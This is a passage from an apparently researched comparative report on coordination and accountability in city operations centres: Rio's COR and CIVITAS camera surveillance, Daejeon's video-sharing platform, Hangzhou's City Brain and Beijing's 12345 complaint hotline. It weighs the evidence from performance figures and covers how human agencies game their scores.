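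The software mostly shows information, and people decide what to do about it. The studies describe people, not software, passing tasks to agencies. Operators can use a wall of screens to combine more than 250 layers of data, including camera feeds, rainfall, bus locations and drivers' reports from the navigation app Waze. Civil defence runs the sirens in areas at risk of landslides. The sirens sound when civil defence and the city's rain-warning service find that rainfall has reached a critical level. The centre declares one of five operational stages, from normal to crisis, to tell agencies and residents how serious a situation is. By 2024 it had added software that forecast crowds and simulated scenarios, which is closer to giving advice.

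### Whom the researchers asked

*Da cidade inteligente à inteligência nas operações urbanas*, by Hojda, Martins and Fariniuk, gives the most detailed account of daily work. They did most of their interviews in the second half of 2015, asking each person to suggest others. They list 16 interviewees: seven people from the private sector, six public officials, two contractors who worked at the centre and one academic. A doctoral researcher and a member of the centre's staff also observed it between October 2015 and September 2016.

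Pinto and Castro interviewed ten of the centre's managers in 2016. Freitas and Nogueira drew on three interviews from 2017, with Paes, with a former chief executive of the centre and with the IBM employee.

Having a colleague on the research team probably helped Hojda and colleagues hear about early quarrels that a visitor would have missed. But all three samples lean towards people who built or ran the centre and had reason to think well of it. The list doesn't name the six officials' employers, so some of them may have come from line departments. None of these studies reports interviews with residents of the hillside favelas, where landslides cause many of the deaths, or with the crews who carry out the work.

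The two most recent studies used no interviews. *Urban resilience in major events* (2026) examines the 2024 G20 summit through direct observation and the centre's own records, which are not public. Oliveira, Machado and Ribeiro, in *O Centro de Operações e Resiliência (COR-Rio) frente aos eventos extremos*, studied official documents and the centre's posts on X during heavy rain from 3 to 6 April 2025. Both can describe how the centre is supposed to work and what it told people, but not whether a department did what the centre asked.

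### What seconded staff do

Agencies did not welcome the centre at first. One official told Hojda and colleagues that departments had worried about losing power and autonomy. A private-sector interviewee who had worked on the project said that placing an employee in the room exposed the department's weaknesses. A contractor said some agencies expected the centre to fail and didn't want to waste staff on it. Employees saw a posting there as a punishment because it took them away from their usual workplace and could mean working nights and weekends. These accounts come mostly from people on the centre's side, so the departments might have given better reasons for holding back.

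The representatives that agencies eventually sent to the control room still reported to their own agencies. Suppose a lorry overturns and spills gravel across an avenue. The control room's coordinator asks the refuse company's representative for a crew. The representative calls the depot with the details it needs (the type of load, the size of truck, which lane is open) and returns with an answer, perhaps that a crew will arrive in 40 minutes because the nearest one is clearing a street market. The coordinator can argue, ask another agency for help or take the matter to someone senior, but the refuse company still decides where its truck goes.

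This example is a reconstruction, because none of the studies follows a single request from the room to a crew, but it fits what the interviewees said about the job. One described calling "my person" in the centre, who could speak immediately to someone from another department. Others called the coordinator a facilitator or a peacemaker and said "he is not anyone's boss". The city created the post because representatives with different bosses and working habits were hard to coordinate. Hojda and colleagues call the result a kind of leadership by negotiation.

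Agencies also tried to keep control of their information. Each agency's press office expected to approve any statement about its service before the centre published it, which was far too slow for live traffic and flood news. The centre's operations chief had to reach agreements directly with the heads of the agencies, and the centre then began publishing information that some agencies had never given the public.

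Absorption helps accountability because the refuse company still runs its own trucks and can be questioned about them, as it could before the centre existed. But a spoken request may leave little evidence. If a representative in Rio answers one with "40 minutes", an investigator may later find when the call was made and when the truck arrived, but not the reason for the delay. In Dehradun, by contrast, letters and usage records proved that the waste module lay idle.

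The arrangement also depends heavily on the representative. During Pope Francis's visit in July 2013, dozens of people surrounded his car and it slowed almost to a halt in traffic. Hojda and colleagues cite the newspaper *O Globo*, which blamed poor communication between the centre and the secretariat handling security for large events. The municipal transport secretary admitted that a representative had not passed the route to the city's traffic chiefs. The centre blamed the driver for taking the wrong lane, and outside specialists blamed planners for having no alternative route. These three explanations could all be true, though each blamed someone different. Contact between the agencies had not ensured that the route reached the right person.

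### The mayor's backing

The centre has no formal authority over the agencies, but its close connection to the mayor gives it some influence. It reports to him through his chief-of-staff department, and its crisis room has a video link to his official residence. The heads of the municipal departments owe him their jobs. If the refuse company turns down a reasonable request, its director may have to explain this to the mayor within the hour. The academic whom Hojda and colleagues interviewed said the centre has no authority but "exposes the problem" and forces agencies to reach an understanding, which caused many fights early on.

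Personal contact also helps the agencies coordinate. One interviewee thought that bringing people physically closer would solve 80% of problems, and another said that putting the agencies in one room would have been worthwhile even if they had only had pen and paper. The 80% is a figure of speech, but both remarks suggest that sharing a room may have helped coordination more than the software did, and a city that buys only the software shouldn't expect the same result.

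The centre's formal position has since become somewhat stronger. A 2018 municipal decree made its chief executive responsible for mobilising agencies and resources in emergencies. However, Pinto and Castro still describe an organisation that relies on agreed protocols and negotiation, with little direct supervision.

Political backing can also disappear. Pinto and Castro warn that a new mayor may see the centre differently. In 2017, after Paes had left office, the municipal conservation secretary told *O Globo* that the city would drift if everyone shut themselves in the centre, and that the same information reached the secretary's phone anyway. This is only one newspaper remark, but it shows how easily a department head can get the centre's information without going there.

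Money is harder to negotiate. The academic gave the example of three departments working together after six in the evening to prevent a problem. Someone has to pay the overtime, divide the bill and justify it to the audit court that examines public spending. After a disaster, a department can act first and justify the expense later. The academic concluded that the rules favor repairing damage over preventing it. This is one person's view, but the incentive is plausible, and a shared screen would not change it.

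### The state's police centre

The mayor's influence extends only to municipal agencies. Rio's two main police forces belong to the state government. The Military Police patrol the streets, and the Civil Police investigate crimes. The state has its own integrated command and control centre (CICC), which opened in May 2013. For *A lógica gerencial-militarizada e a segurança pública no Rio de Janeiro*, Cardoso (2019) studied the centre from 2013 to 2018 through visits and interviews with its managers, and drew on another researcher's fieldwork there during the World Cup.

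The CICC follows a military doctrine with a defined structure of command and obedience, but the police forces and other agencies kept much of their autonomy. Cardoso describes separate databases, duplicated work, withheld information and competition for money and recognition. The planners therefore also relied on bringing representatives together and hoping they would come to trust each other. This apparently worked well during the large sporting events, when everyone was under intense pressure to meet the same deadline, but participants doubted that ordinary work would create the same conditions.

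After nearly three years, officials presented shorter dispatch times as the CICC's most impressive result. Commanders had pressed staff to send police cars sooner. Dispatch time is useful to measure, but a car can leave sooner without arriving sooner or making anyone safer. Between 2013 and 2016, violent deaths in the state rose from 32.7 to 37.6 per 100,000 people, and killings by police rose from 2.6 to 5.6. Cardoso rightly does not blame the CICC for these increases, which had many possible causes, but he concludes that it fell far short of its two main aims, a safer city and better coordination between forces.

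In February 2018, the federal government took over public security in the state and put the army in charge until December. The officer in command had the governor's powers over security and answered directly to the president. While it lasted, this arrangement solved the problem of divided authority by giving the police forces a single superior, but it also moved accountability away from the governor whom the state's voters had elected. In January 2019, a new governor abolished the security department that had run the CICC and gave each police force its own department.

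The city's centre and the state's forces work together. In 2020, the centre still dealt with the police and fire brigade through the CICC, but the G20 study lists the Military Police and the fire brigade among the centre's permanent participants. For the summit, the centre held 90 meetings with more than 40 agencies, and 33 people from six additional bodies, such as the navy and the federal highway police, joined the room. Even then, a separate security committee decided how to protect delegations, and the centre supplied it with video, maps and forecasts.

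Divided control makes coordination slower to arrange and failures harder to explain. If staff at the city's centre see a flooded road and the Military Police don't close it, councillors can question the mayor about the warning but can't compel a police commander to explain the response. State legislators can question the commander but may never see the city's log. Neither group can easily judge the whole event, even if both centres kept good records.

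### Better coordination or better display

Interviewees generally agreed that the city's centre had improved coordination. Previously, a department in a crisis had to find the right people in other buildings before it could start work. Schreiner (2016), in *International Case Studies of Smart Cities*, also judged the centre successful and mature after site visits and interviews with city government representatives, but added that it needed strong institutional support. These accounts are believable, since calling across a room is quicker than calling several offices, but they don't show how much faster help arrived.

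Pinto and Castro's list of deadly rainstorms offers a rough check. It gives the heaviest rainfall and the number of deaths in the city.

| Storm | Rain in 24 hours | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 281.9 mm | 1 |
| March 2000 | 274.5 mm | None listed |
| April 2010 | 304.6 mm | 66 |
| April 2011 (after the centre opened) | 286.0 mm | 1 |
| April 2019 (after the centre opened) | 343.8 mm | 10 |

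The sirens may well have saved lives, but the death tolls can't prove it. Comparing 2010 with the later storms makes the centre look very effective, yet the storms of 1998 and 2000 were nearly as heavy as the one in 2011 and killed at most one person each, long before the control room existed. Where the rain falls, and how many unstable slopes it hits, clearly matters a great deal. Paes himself said that the warning system was not the solution, and that the city had to reinforce slopes and rehouse people.

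The G20 study has a similar weakness. It credits the centre with helping to keep the city safe and moving, but its figures mostly measure effort. For example, it reports 6,240 hours of monitoring over 260 days, which shows that the room stayed open 24 hours a day. Comparing bus journeys or ambulance times with those in an ordinary week would have been more useful.

Critics think the centre is partly a display. Freitas and Nogueira argue that its constant presence in the media makes the city government look all-knowing, and that this image suited a mayor preparing for large events. They also note that cameras were concentrated in the city centre and the wealthy South Zone, and that live traffic news mainly helps people with cars, because bus passengers can rarely choose another route. Oliveira and colleagues found more than 200 posts over the four days of rain in April 2025. They argue that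 the centre's communication, particularly its daily broadcasts with the press, informs residents and also justifies what the city is doing.

But Hojda and colleagues found that live coverage also helped the centre press agencies to respond faster. Journalists in the press room could see and hear the operators, which is unusual openness for a Brazilian public body. Agency directors may find reporters harder to ignore than coordinators. This informal accountability works best where there are cameras and an audience, so agencies probably face less of it over a blocked drain in a poor suburb.

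### Cameras that search for suspects

The city's largest recent investment is in surveillance. In June 2024 it started CIVITAS, a centre that analyses camera and vehicle data for the police and the courts. In January 2026 CIVITAS moved into almost a whole floor of the operations centre's building. Its annual budget rose from 16 million to 180 million reais, and its staff grew from 38 to 110, according to Prefeitura do Rio's *Prefeitura inaugura nova sede da CIVITAS e triplica capacidade operacional* (2026). CIVITAS had more than 10,000 cameras and radars and had supported over 3,500 cases, always at the official request of the security forces or the justice system.

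AI plays a larger role here than in the accounts of the older centre. Prefeitura do Rio's *Rio ganha novas câmeras inteligentes com tecnologia de busca criminal* (2025) describes IRIS, software that lets staff search recorded video by description, such as the colour of a vehicle or what someone was wearing. It can also send live alerts for patterns that staff have registered, including motorbikes on pavements and cars driving the wrong way. The software selects what people see, and the police decide whether to stop anyone. The city hall planned to introduce these functions gradually from the first half of 2026 and was still testing face recognition. Its target is 20,000 municipal cameras by 2028, 15,000 of them with AI.

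These are the city's own announcements, so they are good evidence of what it bought and promised but weak evidence of the system's accuracy, and they give no rate of false alerts. The city says that it produces its reports for investigators "without human interference" and that everything is auditable. Automation may stop an employee from quietly altering a report, but someone still chose the search terms and decided how close a match had to be, and a defendant would need to question that person.

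Paes described CIVITAS as help for the state government, which is responsible for public security. Earlier, when the city announced the expansion, he had said the new cameras would let it work on prevention as well as support (quoted in Prefeitura do Rio, 2025). Prevention is a bigger role that makes the division of responsibility less clear. If IRIS flagged a red motorbike and a patrol stopped and injured the wrong rider, the rider would probably sue the state, whose officer caused the injury. The state might pay without anyone examining the city's alert, and the same error could happen again. Brazil's data protection law may not help either, because it has an exemption for public security.

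The network has spread well beyond the city's own cameras. In March 2026, the city opened the first of its "digital borders", with cameras that read number plates (Prefeitura do Rio, *Rio inaugurates first Digital Border and expands smart surveillance in the city*, 2026). It plans 56 gantries by 2028 and installed the third with the neighbouring city of Duque de Caxias (Barbosa, *Rio terá 56 pórticos para monitorar veículos até 2028*, 2026). In June, CIVITAS agreed to share data with the federal highway police (Prefeitura do Rio, *Rio de Janeiro City Hall and CIVITAS expand integration*, 2026). In July, it partnered with Duque de Caxias's own monitoring centre (Viegas, *Prefeituras do Rio e Caxias firmam parceria de monitoramento digital*, 2026). In August, Rio agreed to exchange video-monitoring data with Niterói, across the bay (Correio do Brasil, *Cidades do Rio e Niterói firmam parceria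 para reforçar segurança*, 2026).

Pinto and Castro had criticised the operations centre for ignoring the wider metropolitan area, where 11.5 million people live. These agreements partly address that criticism, but their purpose is security. Floods also cross municipal boundaries, and a shared system for tracking vehicles won't help Duque de Caxias decide when to start its pumps.

The private companies Light (electricity), 99 (ride-hailing) and Gabriel (security cameras) now also supply CIVITAS with information, including images and records of movement, according to *Parceria com empresas integra dados para combater crimes no Rio* (Moura, 2026). Light already took part in the operations centre to help keep the city running, and its new role in policing may make other agencies warier of sharing their data.

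The state police continue to build their own system. Brasil de Fato describes a 2022 document in which the Military Police justified expanding face recognition by citing violence in Jacarezinho, a favela where a Civil Police raid had killed 27 civilians the year before. The state police are installing 77 face-recognition cameras for New Year's Eve at Copacabana beach (DOL, *Réveillon em Copacabana terá 77 câmeras de reconhecimento facial*, 2026). Someone wrongly identified by a camera in Copacabana may therefore first have to find out whether it belonged to the city or the state.

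The operations centre is trying out a less contentious use. In November 2026, it authorised agreements with two technology companies to test urban monitoring platforms, including for measuring how crowded the beaches are, according to Correio do Brasil's *Rio testa tecnologia para medir lotação nas praias* (2026). The announcement disclosed no financial terms. A crowd count could help the city decide where to send cleaning crews and municipal guards. These all answer to the mayor, so councillors would at least know whom to question if the city sent crews or guards to the wrong beach.

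## What performance records show in Korea and China

People who ran Rio's operations centre thought it had improved coordination, but they could not show how much sooner help arrived. Korean and Chinese cities have published figures that seem to answer such questions. Daejeon, in central Korea, had faster emergency responses and more arrests after its camera centre began sending live video to the fire service and the police. Beijing reports that its agencies now resolve almost every complaint residents make to a city hotline. The two systems have different levels of authority. Daejeon's platform shows video to agencies that make their own decisions, while Beijing's assigns cases to agencies, and the city then ranks the agencies on the results.

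### What the figures can prove

A response time measures how long people wait for help, provided everyone agrees when the clock starts. The figure includes the time a dispatcher spends finding the address if the clock starts when the phone rings, but not if it starts when the vehicle leaves. A short response time also doesn't prove that the crew could do much on arrival.

A closed case is weaker evidence, because it records only that an official said the work was finished. An agency might close a complaint about a blocked drain after clearing it, after promising to clear it, or after explaining that the drain belongs to someone else. Satisfaction scores come from residents rather than officials, but they depend on whom the city asks and what those people expected, and a resident may give a good score to an agency that politely refused to help.

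Even an accurate figure is not enough to establish what caused a change. Daejeon's average emergency response time fell by 88 seconds in two years, but in that time a city might also hire crews, open a fire station or change how it records arrivals. The usual way to estimate the platform's effect is to compare Daejeon with similar cities that had no platform. If their response times fell by, say, 60 seconds, the platform could account for only about 28 of Daejeon's 88 seconds, assuming Daejeon's time would otherwise have fallen by the same amount as theirs.

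Cities joined Korea's national rollout at different times, so researchers could have compared the early cities with those still waiting. *A Study on Methods for the Domestic Diffusion of Intelligent Security Project* (Shin, Han and Lee, 2019) lists two local governments that set up the standard platform in 2015, two in 2016, six in 2017, 12 in 2018 and 15 in 2019. Daejeon's figures only compare the city with itself in earlier years.

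### How Korean camera centres share video

A Korean camera centre usually belongs to a city or district. Kim (2020), in *Innovating Inter-Governmental Collaboration for Smart Emergency Response System*, describes how Daejeon handles a reported fire. The fire service's control room passes the caller's location to the camera centre, which sends back live video from nearby cameras and traffic information. The dispatcher judges what kind of fire it is and tells the crew, who can prepare the right equipment on the way. Before this arrangement, the crew knew only what the caller could describe.

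The centre gives the police similar help with kidnappings, robberies and assaults, and can send video of a suspect's escape route to a patrol car. Families can also register a child or a relative with dementia, who carries a small device with an emergency button. The centre was later linked to the justice ministry's control room for electronic ankle tags, so that the ministry's staff can see the area around someone who has cut off a tag.

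The camera centre only shows information, and the services that Kim describes do not depend on AI. The caller's location determines which cameras are relevant, and people decide the rest. Six traffic police officers working in the building could adjust signals and instruct colleagues on the street, but they did so as police officers. Shin and colleagues concluded that the national platform had improved cooperation and information sharing between agencies, but not crime-prevention technology itself.

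The agencies divided the work during a flood in August 2017, when heavy rain submerged riverside paths and underground roads. The disaster headquarters used the camera centre's video to identify dangerous places and told the responsible bodies to act. The police, rescuers and district offices closed the areas off, and the camera centre put warnings on road signs. An inquiry into a late closure would therefore have started with the headquarters and the agency it instructed, as it would have without the platform, but it would also have had video of what they could see at the time.

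Residents may find that video harder to get. The centre deletes footage after 30 days. In 2017 individuals and companies made 481 requests for footage or data, and the centre released it in 102 cases. In 270 cases the material no longer existed. Early deletion protects the privacy of the people filmed, but someone who takes a few weeks to realise that an agency failed them may find the evidence gone.

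### How Daejeon brought the agencies in

In 2010, different public bodies in Daejeon, a city of 1.5 million people, ran their own cameras. District offices filmed illegal dumping, City Hall filmed illegal parking and each primary school had its own system. The shared centre began as a plan for one new town. When the state-owned company building the town ran short of cash and stopped work for nine months, City Hall funded the centre itself. Officials then extended the plan to the whole city because all its taxpayers were now paying for it.

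One of the five district offices objected to the merger, and a city manager recalled hundreds of discussions. Kim explains that the size and role of an office affect its officials' power and chances of promotion, so losing a control room mattered to them. The police in the same district supported the merger and helped persuade the office. City Hall argued that a centre for one new town would be unfair to everyone else, and that no district could afford to maintain its own network and store its own video. It could also offer space for the city's servers and for the traffic control centre, which had to leave its old building.

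The funding arrangements made joining easier. The national interior ministry paid half the cost of the control-room equipment, and City Hall and the districts paid a quarter each. City Hall maintains the building, while the districts and the education office pay for monitoring in proportion to their number of cameras. This split seems fair, but shared funding also caused delays. Parts of the centre were paid for from different budgets, so officials had to inspect and take possession of each part separately. By then, much of the equipment, ordered under a 2008 contract, was obsolete.

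City Hall could not have persuaded the national police to open their closed network in the same way, because local governments had no means of requiring a connection. The land ministry had spent 10 billion won (about $8.4 million) developing a platform and wanted a city to test it in. It chose Daejeon in 2014, and the city received 1.25 billion won in national support. The ministry also negotiated with the other national agencies, which became more willing to cooperate after the Sewol ferry disaster that April. It signed an agreement with the National Police Agency in July 2015 and with the public safety ministry two months later. Daejeon became the first local government in 60 years to connect to the police network.

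The smart-city company in Hubballi-Dharwad also asked the police for a connection. The police refused, and the state government above them both treated the refusal as beyond its control. In Daejeon, by contrast, a national ministry had an interest in the result and access to the police's superiors. The agreement settled whether the police would share a connection, but it gave the city no say in what officers did with the video.

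The central government's smart-city budget rose from about 4.5 billion won in 2017 to about 290 billion in 2021, according to *Towards a Sustainable Future*, a casebook on the Korean government's smart-city website. Cities that joined after Daejeon could use an existing agreement and often received a subsidy, so the number of cities that adopted the platform is weak evidence that it worked well in the earlier ones.

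### Daejeon's response times and arrests

Kim gives these figures for Daejeon. The crime and arrest figures come from City Hall, which runs the centre.

| Year | Recorded crimes | Arrest rate | Average emergency response | Arrivals within seven minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 45,163 | 67.9% | Not given | Not given |
| 2014 | 47,565 | 77.6% | Not given | Not given |
| 2015 | 49,593 | 80.5% | 7 min 26 s | 63.1% |
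| 2016 | 49,036 | 86.3% | 6 min 30 s | 72.8% |
| 2017 | 46,983 | 88.2% | 5 min 58 s | 78.5% |

The 88-second fall in response times is large enough to matter in a heart attack or a kitchen fire, but its timing only partly fits the platform. Developers worked on the fire service's link from July 2015 to September 2016, yet the 2016 average already showed 56 seconds of the fall. Trial use of the video may explain some of that. It is also not clear why seeing a fire would help the engine arrive much sooner, though the traffic information might.

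The evidence on arrests is weaker. The arrest rate rose by 9.7 percentage points between 2012 and 2014, before the police had any link, and by 7.7 points between 2015 and 2017. An existing trend could account for all of the later rise.

The number of times the centre helped the police provides another check. At the 2015 arrest rate, the crimes of 2017 would have led to about 37,800 arrests, roughly 3,600 fewer than the actual total of 41,417. The centre supplied video for 8,779 police dispatches that year. For the platform to explain the whole increase, about four in ten of those dispatches would need to have led to an arrest that police would not otherwise have made. Some probably did, but four in ten would be extraordinarily high.

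Recorded crime fell by about 5% from 2015 to 2017, but 2015 was the highest year in the table, and crime in 2017 was still above its 2012 level. The city also increased its security cameras from 2,918 to 4,288 over those two years, so any real effect could have come from the extra cameras rather than from sharing their video.

*Smart City Integrated Platform & Smart City Safety Net Service* (2021), a presentation promoting the national platform, gives the same response times for Daejeon but labels them as seconds. It reports a 2.7-point increase in the arrest rate, while Kim reports 7.7 points. The two sources may define the rate differently, so a city thinking of buying the platform should ask for the definition before relying on either number.

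Daejeon's staff also checked how often the video they sent showed the incident, and the city added cameras in areas where this "hit rate" was low. The hit rate is much better evidence about the platform than the citywide crime rate, because it measures what the platform is meant to do and an outsider could verify it by watching a sample of the clips.

### When software chooses the video

Each operator in Daejeon had 200 cameras to watch in 2014 and 329 in 2017. The city trained operators to concentrate on screens showing activity, but nobody can watch that many cameras closely. Software that selects footage, such as Osan's, is a natural response, and Korea's national smart-city plan from 2024 onwards calls for greater use of AI.

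A high number of cameras per operator could mean that the software works well or that operators miss many incidents. To tell which, a city has to count false alarms and missed incidents. If each of the 550 cameras that an Osan operator handles raised just one false alarm a day, the operator would have to dismiss about 23 an hour and would probably dismiss some real alarms too.

Missed incidents are harder to count than false alarms because they leave no alert. One solution is to take a random sample of emergency calls from places with cameras and check whether the software flagged each event. The police and fire service already have records of the calls, so this would require little more than staff time.

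Cities should also keep the software's confidence estimates. Shin and colleagues describe a link between the platform and software that tracks a target from camera to camera. Each match would arrive with the camera number, the time and a similarity score. If officers stopped the wrong person, an investigator could check whether the software had reported a 95% or a 60% match, and ask who had decided that 60% was enough.

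### Traffic signals in Hangzhou

Software has more direct control in Hangzhou, in eastern China. The city government and the technology company Alibaba launched City Brain there in 2016. It analyses traffic video and other data and alerts the police to accidents, but officers decide how to respond. It also adjusts traffic signals directly, including to give ambulances a run of green lights.

Alibaba has said that ambulances in one pilot district took half as long to arrive. This is a before-and-after figure from the company that built the system, and it leaves out delays to people waiting at red lights on other roads. Traffic signals are unusually easy to test, because a city can turn the software on and off in alternate weeks at the same junctions and compare journey times.

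Traffic signals are also institutionally easier to automate than most of a city's work. A traffic light has no budget or chain of command of its own, so changing its timing does not require one department to obey another. Success with signals is therefore poor evidence that software could direct a police force or a water utility.

### How Beijing assigns complaints

Beijing's 12345 hotline receives complaints about problems such as leaking sewage, noise and illegal building. It handled 24.195 million cases in 2024, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025). The hotline differs from a camera centre, but it coordinates many agencies and, unlike Rio's centre, has the formal power to assign them work.

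Agencies used to avoid work that wasn't clearly theirs. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) describes a sinkhole on a busy road in 2018. Hotline staff sent complaints about it to the urban management bureau, then to the local street office and then to the traffic police, and nobody repaired it for nearly two months. Street offices are the lowest level of urban government and have few powers of their own, while the bureaus have the powers but are further from the problem. An official who took on a doubtful case risked being blamed for it, and one told the researchers that the best course had been "to prove it wasn't your job".

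In 2019 the city introduced a reform called *Jiesu Jiban*, or swift response to public complaints. A case now goes through four stages.

1. Reception. One of the hotline's staff, who number about 200, records the complaint and the time. Residents can also complain online.
2. Assignment. Municipal staff or software send the case to an agency, or to several at once. If several share it, the street office normally leads.
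3. Handling. The agencies have seven days to deal with most general complaints.
4. Evaluation. The city checks the result and adds it to the agencies' scores.

Li and colleagues describe an AI system that picks out keywords, recognises complicated cases and assigns them in a way that officials cannot dispute. *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system* (Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, 2024) found that software automates only part of the process and that staff also assign cases. This second account is more cautious and probably describes the whole system better. The AI helps decide who receives a case, but city leaders set the requirement to act, the deadline and the consequences of failure.

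The city scores agencies on their response, resolution and satisfaction rates. It publishes monthly rankings on internal platforms, with an "honour list" for the best performers and a "shame roll" for the worst, and the results affect officials' careers. If an agency misses a deadline, the platform automatically notifies district or municipal leaders. A Communist Party campaign gave the rankings much of their force. One bureau chief told Li and colleagues that a place on the shame roll was a political failure.

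Both research teams had close access to the system. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues drew on a project that the hotline's parent agency commissioned, and Li and colleagues describe themselves as insiders. Each team interviewed 42 people, mostly or entirely officials and hotline staff. Their evidence is strong on how officials experienced the system but weaker on whether residents got what they needed.

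### A shared case and its score

In June 2019 a resident reported an illegal multi-storey building in a narrow alley. The system sent the case to the street office and the district's urban management and planning bureaus, with the street office in the lead. If the planning bureau failed to provide the zoning documents, the urban management bureau could not enforce the rules, the street office would miss the deadline and all three would get a negative mark.

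A published formula from a much smaller city helps show how a shared mark is calculated. The Ningguo City Government's *2021年热线留言办理工作考核细则* (2021), its rules for scoring hotline work, gives a town or street office up to ten points out of 100 for the share of its cases that it closes on time. If these points were awarded in proportion to that share, and Beijing's rule also applied, every agency that shared a case would also share the result.

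In this invented month, a street office has 100 cases, a planning bureau has ten, and one case belongs to both. Excluding the shared case, the street office closes 90 of its 99 cases on time and the bureau closes all nine on time.

| What happens to the shared case | Street office | Planning bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Both act and close it on time | 91 of 100 = 9.1 points | 10 of 10 = 10 points |
| Either one delays and they miss the deadline | 90 of 100 = 9.0 points | 9 of 10 = 9.0 points |
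| The bureau gets the case taken off its list and the street office misses the deadline | 90 of 100 = 9.0 points | 9 of 9 = 10 points |
| They close it on time without removing the building | 91 of 100 = 9.1 points | 10 of 10 = 10 points |

A missed deadline lowers the street office's score by a tenth of a point and the bureau's by a whole point, whichever of them caused the delay. A bureau with few cases therefore has a strong reason to cooperate, but it has an equally strong reason to dispute the assignment, as the third row shows, because getting rid of the case helps its score as much as solving it. The resolution and satisfaction rates are supposed to prevent the outcome in the last row, but they will do so only if someone outside the two agencies checks whether the building is still there.

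The shared mark resembles Bovens's collective accountability, and it can punish an agency that did everything it could. Beijing partly corrects this by showing the details of each case. At a district meeting in 2021, Li and colleagues watched the head of a street office put a case on the screen and tell a bureau chief that a missing inspection report was lowering the street office's score. The bureau had not produced the report for three days. Another official said shaming a bureau like this would have been unthinkable before the reform.

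### What ranking improved

According to Li and colleagues, average resolution times fell from over 20 days to fewer than five by the end of 2022. Municipal data show that agencies resolved 78% of multi-agency complaints through joint handling in 2022, up from 42% in 2017. This is probably the most relevant measure of coordination, but Beijing's overall resolution rate was 97%, which suggests that shared cases remain much harder to resolve than others.

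Shen Binhua, who heads the city agency responsible for the hotline, said that the resolution rate had risen from 53% to 97% over six years (quoted in Wang (2024), *Technology-enabled hotline raises citizens' sense of happiness*). An increase of that size is unlikely to come entirely from changes in how cases were recorded. But the city both runs the system and produces the figures. Officials' careers also began to depend on the rate during the same years, which gave them a new reason both to solve problems and to record them as solved.

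Ranking also encouraged officials to prevent some problems. In June 2019, officials in one district inspected air-conditioner drains in residential compounds because they expected summer complaints. This is better than waiting for calls, but it works best for problems that officials can predict and residents are likely to report.

*"Honor List" and "Shame Roll"* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that ranking changes behaviour. It covers 333 local governments in the capital, with 3,300 observations, and concentrates on those close to the cut-off for each list. A government that narrowly entered the shame roll is probably very similar to one that narrowly escaped it, so any later difference between them is likely due to the list. Governments that entered the shame roll later improved more, while those that entered the honour list improved less, perhaps because they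 were satisfied with their position.

This method has a comparison group, which addresses the main weakness of Daejeon's figures. However, it tests the lists, not the software that assigns cases. Its outcome measure is also the score itself, which rises when an agency repairs a drain but also when it gets better at managing complaints.

### How agencies improve the score without the service

Agencies can dispute jurisdiction, as the planning bureau does in the example. *What has been Revealed by Urban Grid Data of Shanghai* (2018) examined case records from that city's urban management system and found that some problems recurred during handling. Staff explained that departments had returned many cases as outside their responsibilities. The paper recommends more precise categories, which would help with misdirected cases. A department may be right to return a case, so the number of returned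 cases alone cannot measure gaming.

Agencies can also reply to callers without solving their problems. Zhao and Meng (2021), in *官员晋升激励会影响政府回应性么？*, analysed 1.725 million Beijing calls from 2018 and about 281,000 records of follow-up calls. They found that street offices leaned towards procedural responses and district governments towards substantive ones. This may reflect what street offices are able to do as much as what they want to do, since an office that cannot order a demolition, for example, can still return a call promptly.

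Wu Chunlai (2023), in *技术下乡与基层治理双重回应的生成*, found a similar pattern in rural areas, where officials dealt directly with simple requests but gave vague ones a procedural answer. The technology had trouble sorting requests accurately and checking whether they were true, which crowded the system. Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025), in *Mechanical Responsiveness*, studied online petitions using statistics and 2022–2024 interviews, and concluded that local officials under heavy pressure often dealt with demands performatively to satisfy their superiors.

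Closing cases early is a related tactic. Li and colleagues warn that the seven-day limit encourages quick fixes that leave the underlying problem in place. For example, if a broken pipe causes a drain to block every month, a crew could clear the drain each time, and the agency would get credit for twelve closed cases a year without repairing the pipe. A July 2026 article in People's Daily made the same criticism of hotlines across China, finding that some places assess whether an agency handled each case well but not whether that kind of problem became less common.

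Satisfaction scores give officials a reason to pressure the person who complained. An official may ask a resident to give a good rating, or keep calling until the resident agrees. The resident is in a weak position because the same official may handle their next request. Beijing's platform can keep a complainant's identity confidential, for example when the complaint is about local officials who might retaliate. But Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues found that the platform also records whether a household complains frequently and can identify people with drug or mental health problems. This information may help staff respond properly, but it could also make it easier to dismiss someone as a nuisance.

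These studies establish that gaming happens, but they can't show how much of the improvement in scores comes from it. Li Jiayuan's 2021 review of research on public performance scoring, *公共部门绩效评估中的博弈行为*, called for better ways to measure how common gaming is. A city could start by inspecting a random sample of cases a month after they close. Beijing's published rates for 2024 were 96.7% for resolution and 97% for satisfaction, so high that a few hundred site visits would be more informative than another million ratings.

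### Whether more power brings clearer answers

Once Beijing's hotline has assigned a case, everyone knows which agencies had to act and by when, whereas Korea's system leaves this unclear. A bureau chief in Beijing who does nothing may have to explain why at a district meeting, where superiors can judge the explanation and impose consequences. This meets Bovens's definition of accountability. The centres in India and Rio had no routine meeting where the police had to explain themselves and could face consequences. A Korean city can record that it sent the police a video of a fight, but it cannot demand an explanation if no patrol arrives.

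Responsibility is easier for an outsider to trace in Korea than in Beijing. The Korean police decide where to send officers and answer for those decisions through their own hierarchy and the courts, as they did before the platform existed. The camera centre answers for what it showed them. In Beijing, the city agency that oversees the hotline also evaluates officials on the results, so a bureau that receives the wrong case has to object to the same agency that will evaluate it.

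In Beijing's forum, too, officials answer to their superiors. Residents start the process and rate the result, but they cannot attend the meeting, question the bureau chief or remove anyone. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues describe the outcome as "responsibility without accountability" for the central government, and say the pressure falls on front-line staff. Li and colleagues, who are more favourable to the reform, also report heavy strain on these workers, because every minor complaint is now urgent.

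Power to compel an agency is useful only if the agency can comply. In autumn 2022, Beijing residents flooded the hotline with complaints about Covid lockdowns and access to medical care. Street offices could not end a lockdown or open a hospital, but they were assigned the complaints anyway. The officials who had ordered the lockdowns ranked above them in the same hierarchy that judged their performance. The city's resolution rate at the end of that year was still 97%.

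## Who was held responsible after failures in Korea and England

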